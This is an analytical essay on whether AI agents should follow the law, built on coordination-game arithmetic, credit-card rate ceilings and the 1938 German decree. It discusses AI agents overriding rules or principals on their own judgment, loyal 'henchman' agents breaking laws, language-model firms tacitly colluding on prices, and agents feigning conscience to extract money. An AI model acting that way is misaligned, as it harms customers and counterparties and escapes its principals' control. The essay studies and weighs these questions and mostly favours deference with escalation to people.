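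A developer's policy also affects the rule itself far more than one firm's decision does. Purchasing agents will hardly notice if one supplier refuses to yield. But if a model that runs 40% of sales agents refuses in every port dispute, purchasing agents can expect at most 60% of their counterparts to follow the rule. If a second model with another 15% of the market does the same, the share falls below half and insisting is no longer their better option. A developer that takes this damage to the rule into account has a stronger reason to comply than any single supplier.

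The gap doesn't close completely, because the agent still gets the 50 exceptional disputes wrong. The case for strict obedience also weakens as agents improve. If the agent in the example still recognised 90% of the exceptional disputes but wrongly broke the rule in fewer than about 4.7% of the ordinary ones, it would do better by judging for itself than by always obeying. The developer would then have reason to allow exceptions, but would also have to consider that counterparts can exploit them. A purchasing agent that knows a sales agent will abandon a rule for a good enough argument has an incentive to invent one.

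An agent could also take its own error rate into account. In the original example, it is right in only 45 of the 140 disputes (about 32%) where it thinks the rule is wrong. If it knew this, it would usually obey without being trained to. Training agents to obey therefore matters most when they overrate their own judgment or when the developer cannot check their confidence.

Part of the problem also shifts from the agent to the developer. A developer is subject to the law too, and may believe that a particular rule is mistaken or that customers would pay for an agent that breaks it. Lawmakers want every developer to train agents to obey, but each developer may see good reasons for an exception, and deciding in advance does not remove that conflict.

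Sherwin's worry about suppressed evidence has a partial remedy. An agent could follow the rule in the dispute without ignoring the evidence against it, by recording why it thinks the rule errs and sending the record to its principal, who could pass it on to lawmakers. Many records of the same problem might persuade a legislature to add an exception for dangerous ports.

Training agents to obey the law would also remove a check on lawmakers. *Legal Rules and Social Reform* (Sherwin, 1999) argues that a legal system's success depends significantly on a habit of obedience, which laws may disrupt if they differ too much from people's practices and beliefs. Agents trained to obey would keep obeying however large that difference became. This would make reform easier, but it would also make bad laws easier to sustain.

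### Other grounds for law-following AI

The leading proposal for AI agents that obey the law rests mainly on other grounds. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. Its main concern is the danger to life, liberty and the rule of law from what it calls *AI henchmen*, loyal agents that break the law whenever doing so serves their principal. A government staffed by henchmen could abuse its power more easily than one that depends on human officials, some of whom would refuse unlawful orders. The paper also argues that the legitimacy of democratically enacted laws makes them an attractive standard for AI.

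The proposal's opening sentence mentions coordination as one of the things law does for human societies, but coordination is a poor foundation for the proposal. An agent that follows law only because others expect it to has a purely instrumental attitude to law, much like a henchman's. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws so that the police won't stop the car. The smuggler coordinates well with other drivers even though the obedience is instrumental.

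The two arguments also emphasize different laws. *Law-Following AI* gives priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. It leaves open which other laws agents should follow, and allows them to take some legal risk. The coordination argument is strongest for rules on questions such as who pays after a port closes, where several answers would work. An agent that would not commit crimes might still refuse the reduction on the chairs, since refusing would at most be a breach of contract.

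Kolt and colleagues, including O'Keefe and Hadfield, also put legitimacy first, writing that the advantages of aligning AI with law "derive primarily from the public legitimacy of law and its institutional processes". They also value law's methods for balancing competing interests and adapting to change. Of their three lines of research, the closest to coordination uses legal concepts as models for dealing with problems of trust and cooperation.

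They describe legal alignment as a minimum that other approaches to safe and ethical AI can add to. That fits a ban on fraud, because an agent can be more honest than the law requires, but it fits coordinating rules less well. A driver who stops at a green light to let others cross is more considerate than the law requires, but makes the junction less predictable.

Alexander doubts that even a democratic law is in itself a moral reason to act. He cites Heidi Hurd's argument that an objectionable law may carry no more weight when it comes from a legislature than when it comes from a dictator. Coordination does not give an AI agent a general reason to obey the law, and if Alexander and Hurd are right, a law's origin does not either. The dangers of lawless agents would still be a reason to design agents that obey laws against serious harm, but that reason depends on what those laws forbid.

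### Fixed rules and a living order

Hadfield objects to making agents follow law by training them on its content as though that content were fixed. With Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, she includes law-following AI among approaches that implicitly treat democratic values as something developers can collect in full and encode. They consider these approaches worth pursuing but inadequate on their own, because a democratic order consists of people's actions and beliefs as well as the content of its laws. Even a clear statute has little effect if police, judges and other officials stop acting on it.

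Such an order also changes. A country that once let people drive without seatbelts may now require them, and people adjust. An agent trained before the change would keep applying the old rule unless it could learn the new one. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore want agents that can read the current order as they act, from its institutions and how people respond to violations.

The criticism that agents would follow a fixed encoding of the law doesn't quite fit O'Keefe's proposal. *Law-Following AI* rejects the older idea of hard-coding a small set of rules, and expects agents to look up the applicable law, keep up with changes in it and consult lawyers in hard cases. The remaining disagreement is about what an agent should follow when the written law and the community's practice differ. For example, Google's self-driving car followed the written rule at a four-way stop but couldn't get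 through, because it didn't account for how people applied the rule.

Hadfield's approach works better for coordination, because an agent needs to know what its counterparts will do. But past practice can be a poor guide just after a law changes. On 1 January, an agent that watched only other agents would still expect the buyer to insist on the old seller-pays rule. It would also need to know whether traders in that market usually switch when the law changes. If they do, it should follow the new statute from the first day, before it has seen anyone else do so.

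## Harmful, unjust and conflicting laws

The need to coordinate gives an AI agent a reason to follow whichever workable rule is in force, even if its principal would have chosen another. But besides settling which rule applies, some laws may raise prices for people outside the deal or shut people out of the market. In other cases the law gives no single answer, because two countries' laws conflict or because everyone ignores the statute.

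### Rules that could have been different

At 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, although voters had rejected the change by a large majority in a referendum twelve years earlier. Someone who had voted against it still had an overwhelming reason to keep right that morning, because everyone else was about to. The government's arguments for the change had no bearing on what a driver should do. But this reason has limits, since a driver should still cross the centre line to avoid hitting a child.

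For late deliveries, one rule may be better than another. Suppose sellers can insure against port closures more cheaply than buyers, so the two firms together save $6,000 if the seller bears the loss and $3,000 if they split it. But the law makes the buyer pay. Under McAdams and Nadler's Hawk/Dove payoffs, with each point worth $15,000, the firms' combined score would be 2 points per dispute if every agent followed the law and 2.4 if every agent followed a seller-pays rule.

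Now suppose 80% of agents follow the better rule on principle and the other 20% follow the law. When a purchasing agent that follows the better rule meets a sales agent that follows the law, both insist and they reach a standoff. This happens in 16% of disputes (0.8 × 0.2). The average combined score is about 1.65, so the firms would do better if everyone followed the law, even though it is the worse rule.

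More generally, let *q* be the share of agents that follow the better rule and *b* the extra saving in points. The average combined score is 2 − 4*q*(1 − *q*) + *bq*(1 + *q*)/2. This is higher than 2, the score when every agent follows the worse rule, only if *q* is greater than (8 − *b*)/(8 + *b*). That threshold is about 90% for a saving of $6,000 and about 78% for a saving of $15,000.

These figures support following a second-best law while it is in force, but not keeping it forever. If the reformers win everyone over within a year, the firms lose about 0.35 points per dispute during that year and gain 0.4 per dispute in every year after it. A legislature can avoid most of the loss by announcing a date for the change, as Sweden did, if agents switch on that date.

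### A legal maximum that may have become the price

In the 1980s, state laws limited the interest that most American credit card issuers could charge, usually to 18%. In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, Knittel and Stango (2003) tested whether banks used these limits for *tacit collusion*, coordinating on high rates without discussing them.

Suppose two banks share $100 million of card balances and would break even at an interest rate of 14%. If both charge 18%, they split a profit of $4 million a year. A bank that charges slightly less can take nearly all of that profit for one year, but the other then cuts its rate too and neither makes any profit again. If a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today, colluding is worth 2/(1 − δ) million dollars to each bank and undercutting is worth about 4 million, so the banks can keep colluding if δ is at least one half.

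The same calculation works at 15%, 16% or 17%, so the banks have many possible equilibria. A number in a statute can show each bank which rate the other is likely to expect. Collusion gets harder as the number of banks grows. With *n* equal banks, δ must be at least 1 − 1/*n*, so banks that value next year's dollar at 90 cents can collude in groups of up to ten.

Knittel and Stango used banks' most common credit card rates from 1979 to 1989. Their main difficulty was that a bank charging the 18% ceiling might not have been colluding, because it might have charged more if the law had allowed it. Their statistical model therefore separates banks constrained by the ceiling from banks that charged the ceiling rate but would have charged less under competition.

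Knittel and Stango (2001) report in a working paper of the same title that well over half of issuers charged exactly the maximum rate, and that a statistically significant share did so even though they would not have charged more without the ceiling. Collusion was more likely in concentrated markets and less likely where the ceiling was higher. The published version concludes that collusion was widespread in the early 1980s but became harder to sustain as the market became national. The gap between card rates and banks' own cost of funds was wider in states with relatively low ceilings than in states with none, the opposite of what a law to protect borrowers should achieve.

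A rival explanation is local monopoly. *Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly?* (Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan, 2024) describes how Bank of America at first licensed only one bank in each area to issue its card. A local monopolist has no competitors to coordinate with, so it needs no focal point.

Their data, from about 200 banks between 1975 and 1982, show that weak competition mattered. When the central bank unexpectedly cut interest rates, banks whose lowest card rate was already below 18% did not reduce it. But by the next quarter they had passed on about 30% of such cuts to their cheapest personal loans and about 45% to their cheapest car loans, although the same legal caps applied. So a ceiling at most helps sellers that already face little competition to settle on a price, and does not produce collusion by itself.

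Other evidence is mixed. *Collusion through price ceilings?* (2011) describes laboratory markets designed to make a focal-point effect as likely as possible. Sellers in them still colluded no more often with a ceiling than without one. *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets*, a blog post, quotes a study of petrol prices in eight cities in eastern Canada between 1999 and 2007. The study linked ceilings to higher prices but could not confirm collusion without data on individual firms. Knittel and Stango's result is therefore good evidence that a ceiling can become a target, but not that it usually does.

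A bank that charges 16% obeys an 18% ceiling as fully as one that charges 18%, so a pricing agent that defers to law has no reason to match the maximum. The danger is an agent that uses the statute to predict its rivals' prices. Such an agent could find every state's ceiling almost instantly, and language models running simulated firms have already divided a market without exchanging messages. If the two banks in the example coordinate, their customers pay them an extra $4 million a year.

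### A clear law that shuts people out

On 12 November 1938, the German government decreed that from 1 January 1939 Jews could no longer run shops or mail-order businesses, sell goods at markets or work as independent craftsmen. It published the decree in advance and used an existing legal definition of who was Jewish, based mainly on a person's grandparents. An AI purchasing agent that obeyed the law regardless of its content would have removed every Jewish shopkeeper and craftsman from its supplier list when the decree took effect.

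Legal philosophers have argued over whether a law this unjust can still have the formal virtues of good law. Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that lawmaking has an "inner morality", which requires rules to be general, public, clear, consistent, stable, possible to obey and directed at future conduct, and officials to apply them as written. H. L. A. Hart replied that these are only principles of effective rule-making and are "compatible with very great iniquity". He compared them to a poisoner's principles for doing the job well, which do not make poisoning any more moral.

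Fuller believed that in practice the two rarely go together. He pointed to the Nazis' use of secret and retroactive laws, and argued that lawmakers who discriminate by race have trouble defining it clearly. Louisiana's Separate Car Act of 1890, which required railway conductors to seat passengers by race, supports his argument. Homer Plessy challenged the law, and seven of his eight great-grandparents were white. When the Supreme Court upheld it in 1896, it left the states to decide who counted as white.

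The 1938 decree supports Hart because it was clear enough for officials to apply. Hadfield and Weingast's boycott model also supports him, since in it a law can have every formal virtue and still leave out a group whose help nobody needs. Fuller's practical safeguard would be weaker in a market of AI agents. If a public register recorded each owner's religion or ancestry, an agent could apply a discriminatory law without judging doubtful cases.

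The need to coordinate gives agents little reason to obey a law that excludes suppliers because of their religion. Two firms can agree on who bears the loss from a closed port whatever the supplier's religion. If a retailer keeps buying from an excluded supplier, both are willing to trade, so there is no standoff for the law to resolve.

The situation changes if other traders punish the retailer. Suppose it earns $20,000 a year from the supplier's goods and would lose $50,000 in a boycott. It does better to drop the supplier if it thinks a boycott is more than 40% likely. Every retailer might dislike the law and still obey it because each expects the others to join a boycott. Each retailer then has a real reason to comply, but that reason is the same threat that keeps the exclusion going. If traders expected no boycott, they could coordinate just as well on everything else, and the excluded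 suppliers could still sell.

AI agents might also exclude people when no law tells them to. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns in training that men commit more violent crime than women. To avoid assisting a crime, it might refuse a man's request that it would have granted to a woman. An agent that tries hard to obey the criminal law could therefore break the law against discrimination.

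### Whose benefit counts

Even players in a coordination game can be worse off because the others have coordinated. Wax (2000), in *Expressive Law and Oppressive Norms*, accepts the basic elements of McAdams's focal point theory but asks what happens in Hawk/Dove games when people cannot change roles.

McAdams's original article used the same payoffs as his later experiments, except that a clash cost each player 2 points. Without a convention, each player insists a third of the time and averages about 0.67 points. If a convention lets one group always insist and makes the other always yield, the first group gets 2 points and the second gets nothing. The combined score rises from about 1.33 to 2, so the convention looks efficient, but the group that yields would be better off without it. If people regularly changed roles, everyone would average 1 point.

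Wax calls such fixed conventions oppressive and thinks they often form around race, sex or ethnicity without help from law. They are hardest to change when a clash hurts the weaker side more. In one of her examples, resisting a determined opponent instead of yielding lowers the weaker player's score by 15 points and the stronger player's by only 4.

McAdams expected such conventions to change through "cranks", people who suffer little from conflict and so can defy them. Wax expects change to come mainly from people in the weaker position who are angry enough to accept losses, and she thinks law can encourage them. AI agents might make this kind of change rarer. An agent that always chose the best reply for its principal would yield every time, and if everyone in the weaker group used one, nobody would start resisting. Principals could instruct their agents to resist, but they would bear the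 losses from the clashes.

Coordination therefore does not always benefit everyone. Cardholders pay for the banks' coordination without taking part in it. The excluded suppliers are not allowed to take part, and people stuck in the yielding role lose even though they do. The default rule for port closures more plausibly benefits everyone when most firms both buy and sell and no outsider pays for the settlement.

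### Two laws for one deal

Suppose the retailer's country makes the seller bear losses from port closures, while the supplier's country makes the buyer bear them. If each agent defers to its own country's law, both insist in every dispute. Each firm then scores −1 in McAdams and Nadler's later version of the game, compared with an average of 0.5 if there were no law.

Conflicts between default rules are fairly easy to resolve. The agents can name one country's law in the contract before either knows whether the port will close. If they don't, courts have rules for choosing one. In the European Union, for example, the law of the seller's country normally governs a contract for the sale of goods. Both agents should then defer to that law, even the one it disadvantages. A court elsewhere might use a different rule, so naming the law in advance is still safer.

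A contract cannot settle a conflict between laws that the parties have no power to change. In 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran. A European regulation forbids firms in the EU to comply with those sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the prohibition applies even when no American authority has ordered a firm to comply, but that national courts must consider whether enforcing it would cost the firm too much.

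An agent in Telekom's position may have no lawful option, because continuing the contract risks American penalties and ending it may break European law. Coordination gives it no reason to prefer either law. It should stop and tell its principal, who can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions. Checking for such conflicts before signing would be better still, although refusing a customer because of the sanctions may also be illegal.

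Judges in the same country can disagree too. *Law-Following AI* imagines a single federal trial judge whose ruling changes how every law-following agent reads a statute. The agents would stay coordinated, but they would all copy any mistake the judge made. The article suggests that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country could hear such cases instead.

### A rule that nobody follows

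An old statute might require a paper copy for an order for goods to be binding, although traders have treated electronic orders as binding for decades. Suppose a retailer's agent follows the usual practice and orders 10,000 chairs electronically, without sending a paper copy. If the seller's agent follows the statute's text, it will wait for the copy before starting production, and the retailer won't get the chairs it planned its spring sales around.

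When trading practice conflicts with a statute, the practice is the focal point, because each side expects the other to follow it. The statute may still be valid. Scots law allows some very old statutes to lapse through disuse, but most legal systems do not. An agent may therefore have to choose between what the law requires and what traders expect.

The two firms' need to coordinate is a reason to follow the practice in their dealings. The sales agent should start making the chairs and ask for a paper copy as a precaution. It should not stay silent about the statute in order to give the supplier a way out of the deal if the price of wood rises. If getting the paper would delay the order, the agent should let its principal decide whether to take the legal risk.

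A common practice does not excuse harm to outsiders. If every furniture maker skips a legally required fire test, each maker's agent can predict that the others will too. But the test protects customers, and skipping it exposes them to the same risk of fire whether or not other makers also skip it.

If enough agents followed the text, they could change the practice. Lawfare notes that automated compliance can give force to rules that officials rarely enforce and that legislators never meant anyone to apply so strictly. If a paper copy costs $4 and traders place a million orders a year, universal compliance would cost them $4 million annually for a requirement that the legislature may have forgotten. People also dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Lawfare cites a speed camera that Zurich removed after it generated millions in fines.

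Strict compliance has some advantages. If everyone breaks a rule, officials can use it to punish whomever they dislike, and compliance prevents this. It may also make the rule's burdens obvious. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. That works best when the people who bear the burden can vote, but the victims of the 1938 decree had no power to repeal it, however strictly officials enforced it.

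### Refusing an order and disobeying a law

People's willingness to cooperate also affects what a government can do. Basu points out that police and judges must choose to follow the law, and Hadfield and her co-authors argue that the same applies to private businesses. Suppose a president tells employers to fire workers who oppose decrees that the legislature never approved. Courts may take years to stop this, so the outcome depends largely on whether employers refuse and whether they think other employers will approve.

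An employer who refuses this demand is not breaking the law, because the president had no legal power to make it. An agent that follows the law should refuse too. If every employer used such agents, the president would face far more resistance than from nervous managers. This protection could be especially valuable inside government. As Lawfare points out, legal immunity and the prospect of a pardon already weaken the threat of punishment for officials, and the fear of prison does not deter an AI agent.

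This protection depends on who tells the agents what the law is. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. *Law-Following AI* asks whether agents in government could refuse to follow one. If they could not, a president might get them to carry out an unlawful order by declaring it lawful. The article considers having agents predict what a court would decide, ignoring the possibility of a bribe or a pardon. But many rules that limit the executive never come before a court, so there may be no ruling to predict.

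Under the 1938 decree, a shopkeeper who kept buying from a Jewish supplier in 1939 was disobeying a law that German courts treated as valid. An agent designed to refuse only illegal orders would have enforced the decree. Such an agent would resist a president who broke the law, but it would obey a dictator who could change the law to make his orders legal. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that these agents could become tools of repression under an authoritarian government, for example by preventing acts of resistance or reporting dissidents.

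Disobedience also helps good legal systems improve. *Law-Following AI* accepts that some of it is probably necessary for law to evolve, and Lawfare's proceedings express doubt that agents should comply perfectly with many laws. Plessy's case shows how a breach can test a statute. He deliberately sat in a carriage reserved for white passengers, and the railway, which disliked paying for extra carriages, cooperated with the activists who had planned his arrest. He lost, but later challenges to segregation succeeded. An AI ticketing agent that enforced the law perfectly would not have let him board. He could perhaps have sued over the refusal, but the railway could not have helped by letting him break the law.

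### How far deference should go

An agent can limit its deference to law in several ways without judging every law on its merits. One is to defer unless a law's injustice passes a threshold. The German jurist Gustav Radbruch similarly proposed in 1946 that judges should apply even an unjust statute unless its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. German courts later relied on his formula to convict East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape.

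A high threshold for refusing to follow a law would do little harm to coordination, because disputes over port closures would fall far below it. The 1938 decree would clearly exceed it. Cases near the threshold are harder, because agents from different developers may disagree about them and traders cannot predict which laws the agents will follow.

Agents will also make mistakes, mostly about ordinary laws. Suppose one in every 1,000 rules an agent meets is intolerably unjust. If the agent recognises 95% of the unjust rules and wrongly condemns 0.5% of the rest, it will object to about six rules in every 1,000, and about five of those objections will be mistaken. An agent that objects to a law should therefore normally pause the deal and bring in a person, rather than break the law on its own judgment.

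Limiting deference to commercial matters would cover the late delivery, but it would also cover the 1938 decree and the ceilings on card rates, which were commercial laws too. It would be better for agents to defer, for the sake of coordination, only to rules that mainly affect the parties and that the parties could have changed by agreement. This would include a default rule for port closures but not a ban on trading with a religious group. Agents would still have reasons to obey laws against fraud or violence, because those laws prevent harm.

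A third approach would let an agent refuse to carry out an unjust law but not pretend to comply. The agent would tell its principal, and the other side where necessary, which task it will not perform. Other traders could then plan around the refusal, whereas if the agent hid it, they would still rely on the task being done. Martin Luther King asked people who broke unjust laws to do so openly and accept the penalty. An AI agent cannot accept a penalty itself, so its principal should decide whether to risk one.

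Open refusal is easy to abuse in a Hawk/Dove dispute. A sales agent could announce that its conscience forbids it to follow the seller-pays rule, and so pressure the buyer into bearing the $30,000 loss. The right to refuse should therefore let an agent decline to take part in a wrong, such as removing a supplier because of its owner's religion, but not let it keep money that the law gives to the other side.

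Openness can also endanger the people it is meant to help. In 1939, someone who quietly kept buying from a banned supplier could do more good than someone who told the authorities about it. An agent that hands the task back to a person leaves that person free to buy quietly, as long as the agent does not report what the person does next and the firm can still place an order without the agent.
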